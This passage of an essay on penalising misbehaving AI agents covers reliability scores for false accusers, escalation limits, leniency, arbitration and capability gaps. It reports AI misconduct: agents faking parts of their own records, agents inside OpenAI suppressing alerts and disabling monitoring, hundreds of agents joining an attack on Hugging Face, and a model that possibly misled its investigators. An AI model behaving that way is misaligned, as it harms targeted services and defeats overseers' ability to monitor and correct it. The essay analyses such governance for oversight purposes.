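Ye and Steinhardt tested their remedies for false reports in 12 combinations of setting and type of misaligned agent. Having a small language model check the reports helped in all 12, but a false accuser could try again. They then removed any agent whose report failed the check. This worked very well against agents told to abuse the reporting system, but it also removed honest agents that had made a mistake. In one combination, it did worse than removing agents at random.

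The reliability score was a more forgiving solution. If an agent has made v accurate reports and f false ones, and the penalty factor is 3, its score is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f)).

A newcomer starts with a score of two thirds, just enough for its report to trigger a check. One false report cuts the score to one third, and a second cuts it to one sixth. Scores add up when several agents report the same target, so two accusers with one third each can still trigger a check together. An agent that mixes true and false reports steadily loses influence, much of which it could keep without escalation. This system came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations.

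A score for accusers can't make up for false evidence. Some of OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own records, so a checker should prefer records that the accused agent can't alter, such as the logs of a website it visited.

People can also make false accusations, which none of these simulations tested. Johnson proposes lowering an accuser's reputation after a complaint fails, and lowering it more if the accuser had claimed it was urgent. This would discourage malicious complaints, but it might also silence a website owner who has good reason to suspect a crawler and can't prove whose it is.

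### Fast barriers and slow penalties

If each side answers with 1.2 times the harm it has just suffered, the 38th reply does about a thousand times the harm of the first act. Two farmers who made one reply a day between them would take more than five weeks to reach that point, and somebody would probably step in first. Two AI agents who made one reply a second would take 38 seconds. A retaliation ratio that neighbours could survive for a while may therefore be ruinous between AI agents.

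Some of the proposed systems slow escalation. Johnson limits how many disputes an agent can open in a given period. In the simulated market, the program rejected 244 requests to suspend a firm because the signs of collusion had not lasted long enough. A stricter rule could require a person's approval for anything harsher than a warning and keep each response less harmful than the act that provoked it.

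But defenders sometimes have to act fast. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and nobody would want the company to wait a day before shutting the agents out. It probably makes sense to allow barriers immediately and penalties only after a delay, because a mistaken block is usually easier to undo than a public accusation or a counterattack. Johnson's system would hide content at once if an urgent complaint seemed credible, then review the case and restore the content if the complaint was unfounded.

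It is unclear how well such limits would hold in a real feud between AI agents, because the firms in the experiment's market could not retaliate against the program that fined them.

### A way back

In the simulated market, warnings and suspensions expired. After two rounds of improvement, a firm earned a credit it could use to reduce a fine. The program granted 30 credits, and the firms used 24. The researchers reported results only for the complete system, so it is hard to say how much the credits contributed to the fall in collusion.

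Johnson adds a separate route for broken agents. If an agent's errors look random, the system treats them as a malfunction, reduces the agent's influence and puts its work in a slow queue while the operator repairs the agent. The malfunction doesn't count as an offence unless the repair takes too long. This would spare operators who had made an honest mistake, although a clever offender could make its errors look random.

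Ye and Steinhardt's formula makes it hard for an agent to recover its score after false reports. After one false report, an agent needs six accurate ones to return to its starting score. After two it needs 18 in total, and after three it needs 36. Even an honest agent that is wrong one time in ten would see its score fall to about 0.36 after 100 reports and 0.22 after 200. The simulations lasted only 15 rounds, too few for this to matter much. A system that ran for years would have to let old mistakes expire, as neighbours forget who left a gate open.

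Idowu and colleagues also suggest sparing the first agent that reports its own collusion. Competition authorities already do this with companies. The truck maker MAN escaped a fine of around 1.2 billion euros by revealing a European cartel it belonged to. Such an offer could break up a conspiracy among AI agents, but Ye and Steinhardt's results suggest that it would also lead to confessions that falsely implicate competitors.

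After an AI agent harms a person, that person or someone they trust should be able to test whether the agent's instructions or training have changed.

### Who judges

Johnson would let experienced agents arbitrate disputes and leave the final appeal to people. Johnson notes that agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so a panel of AI judges may be less reliable than it looks. If five judges are each wrong in one case out of ten, the majority will be wrong in fewer than one in a hundred when their errors are independent, but in one in ten when they always err together.

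Human judges also face difficulties. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, which gave them more than a thousand records. But OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. They had far too much material to review in six days, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

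A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access given to the US agency that investigates transport accidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and examine the most serious ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers.

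A court can demand evidence that a company would rather withhold, but it is slow. Blycha and colleagues argue that courts can't keep up with agents acting at machine speed. California took four months to file its suit, and the trial hasn't started. That is too slow to stop an attack, though it may be fast enough to influence how a company runs its next test.

### When one side is far more capable

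An AI system far more capable than the people around it might need as little from them as Frank Ellis needed from his neighbours. It could also gain more from each crossing and hide its crossings better. If it gained 500 dollars from each crossing and people noticed one in 20, the penalty would have to exceed 10,000 dollars to deter it, compared with just over 100 for the rancher whose cow ate the hay.

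Detection may already be getting harder. Boone reports that OpenAI found agents inside the company that could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and that its own research found more capable models harder to supervise.

Mild sanctions also carry information, however, as a call about a loose cow does. An AI system that meant to respect the boundary could use that information, no matter how capable it was. The lowest steps might therefore still be useful as messages after they stopped working as threats. Their usefulness would depend on how many systems meant to comply, and the evidence on that is poor. The LessWrong copy of the investigation mentions an agent that recognised the attack on Hugging Face as malicious and refused to take part, but hundreds of others joined.

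People can also keep pressuring the operator as long as it can switch the system off. If California is right that OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing, a fine could not have made it stop them in time. But the prospect of a large enough fine might persuade a company not to run agents it can't watch.

The penalties that a capable AI system imposes on people need limits as well. When a person wrongly blocks an agent, the operator usually loses some time, but a capable agent that wrongly punishes a person could do serious damage before anyone notices. It would be safer to let AI systems refuse, leave or complain to their operators, and to let only people take harsher steps, much as Claude can end a chat but only Anthropic can close the account. However, if AI systems turn out to have interests that matter, this arrangement would leave them dependent on others to protect those interests.

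Starting with a mild penalty also assumes that the injured party can recover from the first offence, as a farmer can usually recover from losing some hay. If a single crossing by a capable AI system could do irreparable harm, even the harshest penalty would come too late, and people would have to rely on barriers they had built before switching the system on.
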